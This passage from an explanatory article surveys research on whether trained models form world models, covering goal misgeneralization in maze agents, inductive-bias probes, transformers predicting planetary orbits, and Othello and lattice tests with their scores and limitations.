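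Behaviour can also point to the wrong feature. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that such choices correlated with the preferences for red or green lines mentioned earlier, so they probably come from the same arbitrary choice of colour channel. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, so an agent that detected only green would see the gem and miss the red line, and could choose the yellow object every time without having a category for yellow.

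A third agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, much as GPT-OSS-20B made detours for a useless key. Training had never required the agent to distinguish needed keys from surplus ones, and it treated them alike.

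*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) changes the environment to test whether an agent intended to get the coin. If the agent moves right to get the coin, it should stop doing so once the coin is guaranteed. The standard agent doesn't adapt this way, while an agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end when the coin is directly in front of it. The method assumes that the agent and the observer share a causal model of the environment, which is a large assumption here because part of the question is whether the agent has a separate variable for the coin.

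### Teaching a model new labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a more systematic test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one never reads activations. It teaches the model new tasks and examines how the model generalises:

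1. Choose a set of states and work out which state each input leads to.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs.
4. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
5. Repeat with new labels, for 100 datasets in all.

Two measures summarise the answers:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state), and D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

R-IB falls when the model's groupings are too fine, and D-IB falls when they are too coarse. Suppose that in the ten-state example the chosen states are s1 to s5, ignoring wall colour, and the labelled examples include s1 between red walls but not between blue ones. A model that ignores colour will give the same answer for s1 with either colour, but a model that distinguishes the colours may give different answers, which lowers R-IB. A model that uses only the policy-preserving groups will always give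 s1 to s4 the same answer, which lowers D-IB.

Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of 0.5. The study rescales both measures so that 1 is perfect. On that scale, the model with policy-preserving groups would get 1 for R-IB but 0.4 for D-IB, because six of the ten pairs of different states would always get the same answer. Neither measure means much alone, because a model that always answers "0" has a perfect R-IB and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

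### Orbits without Newton

In the main experiment, a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, those positions follow from a state made up of relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers taught the model numerical functions of this state and compared its answers with those of a learner that received the state directly. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

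They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same search found Newton's law every time when they used the learner that received the true state.

That comparison is slightly unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit reveals little about the mass. However, the model also predicted force badly when the researchers removed this problem by rescaling the forces within each system, and when they used pairs of bodies with similar masses.

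Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic difficulty in how the model represented position. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input showed which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear probe of the vectors the model learned for these tokens recovered position with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

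Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. A model that saw only the last two positions encoded force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999), but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). A model that saw 100 positions encoded the orbit's shape almost perfectly (0.998) and force less well (about 0.9). For short steps of length Δt, the next position is approximately

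r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + acceleration × Δt²,

so acceleration is what a model with two positions still has to work out. A model with a longer history can fit an ellipse instead, and this gave smaller errors. The world was the same in both cases, so what the models encoded depended on the information available for the prediction. These results come only from probes, however, not from interventions.

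### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the simpler version of their test to a lattice, a line of up to five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares it to a frog hopping between lily pads and calling out "right", "left" or "stay". The model reads the calls, and the state is the frog's position. They also tested models on Othello, where the model reads a list of moves and the state is the board. The models included older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), a transformer, and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. After ordinary training, their top predictions were legal every time in the five-position lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

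| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without prior training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores on the lattice were high when it had two positions and fell as the researchers added more. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Othello models don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

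The last row makes the Othello result harder to interpret. A transformer with no Othello training before fine-tuning scored about as well on R-IB as the trained one, and better on D-IB. It can't have learned how discs flip, so it must have relied on something simpler, perhaps which squares players had used. The 210 ten-move openings in the test were meant to block this shortcut, because they contain the same moves in different orders. But nine-tenths of the test inputs were shorter beginnings of these openings, which often contain different moves from one another.

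Random labels also differ from most useful properties of a board, such as which player has more discs, because those properties usually stay the same when one disc changes. A model could represent every disc and still tend to predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its D-IB even if its activations didn't merge any boards.

### Boards with the same legal moves

To see what the models might be grouping by instead, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five models showed a gap in this direction, in both the lattice and Othello. So the models tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same moves, which is the coarsest grouping that lets them predict a legal next move.

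The transformer only tended to group boards by their legal moves. If it had grouped them purely this way, the first figure would be zero. Boards that allow the same moves probably also resemble each other in other ways. In the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs that allow different moves are 2.3 steps apart. A model that simply gave nearby positions similar answers would produce the same kind of gap. Comparing positions 2 and 3 with positions 1 and 2, which are also one step apart, would remove the difference in distance.

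The paper also reports on models fine-tuned to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. This fits the paper's account, but many discs have no effect on the legal moves at a given moment, so some matches could occur by chance. A useful comparison would be boards with the same number of errors in random places.

### Following one state through many moves

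*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 paper by the same group, describes similar tests that don't use fine-tuning. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the model allows differ as they should.

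Checking only whether the next move is legal would miss most errors. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. But if column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and three on another, playing there three times in a row is legal only on the second. The tests look for the shortest continuations that separate two states in this way. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after the moves leading to one state but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the states. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, any continuation that the model allows after only one of them is an error.

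The table gives results for the Manhattan taxi models and for two Othello models, one trained on tournament games and one on synthetic games. For the last column, the researchers replaced about 10% of moves with random legal ones and counted how many routes or games stayed valid.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
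| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Probes recovered the current intersection from the shortest-path model's activations with 91% accuracy, but this good score didn't guarantee good behaviour off the usual routes. The random-walk model told different situations apart almost perfectly, but its behaviour was too fine-grained because it often treated the same situation differently after different routes.

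The compression test is strict because it samples 30 continuations and fails a pair of sequences if it finds even one disagreement. If continuations averaged 50 turns, each pair would get 1,500 comparisons, and independent errors at a rate of one in 2,000 would fail about half the pairs. A score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with the largely accurate map that Beckmann and colleagues later found in this model's activations.

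The Othello results from 2024 and 2025 also seem to conflict. The synthetic-game model was nearly perfect on the 2024 tests, while the models in the 2025 study scored much lower on the inductive bias probe. The studies used different networks, but they also measured different abilities. The 2024 tests measure whether a model distinguishes boards while predicting moves, and the 2025 probe measures whether it uses the same distinctions to learn something new.

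### When a model has a distinction but doesn't reuse it

A low inductive-bias score doesn't show that a network lacks a distinction. Probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, and a network might have that information without relying on it when it learns random labels. Language models sometimes fail to use information they represent. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that the representations models form from their input are "largely inert" when a later task calls for them. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a linear probe on a frozen model's activations detected whether an industrial machine had a fault with about 86% accuracy, but the model didn't reliably report the fault when asked.

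Vafa and colleagues' own data show that the Othello models could reuse some of what they had learned. They trained the models on three simple properties of the board, including which colour had more discs. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on that property from 75.4% to 95.6%, although the untrained transformer had better inductive-bias scores. The paper reports that models with better scores learned the three properties better, but it gives the correlations without their signs. The correlations with accuracy, calculated from its tables using its combined score R-IB / (1 − D-IB), are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so models with better scores tended to do worse. The correlations remain negative without the untrained RNN, which is an extreme case.

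Fine-tuning may also change the representations it is supposed to measure, as *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues. The scores do depend on how much the model learns. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, so its groupings looked too coarse. With 500, it had an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85, so they looked too fine. Still, a model that generalised according to the board state should score well on both measures given plenty of examples, so the R-IB of 0.58 is evidence that this one didn't.

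Probing the activations before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. If a probe can recover the board before but not after, fine-tuning probably damaged the representation. If it can recover the board both times and the model still gives different answers for identical boards, the model represents the board but isn't using that representation for the new task.
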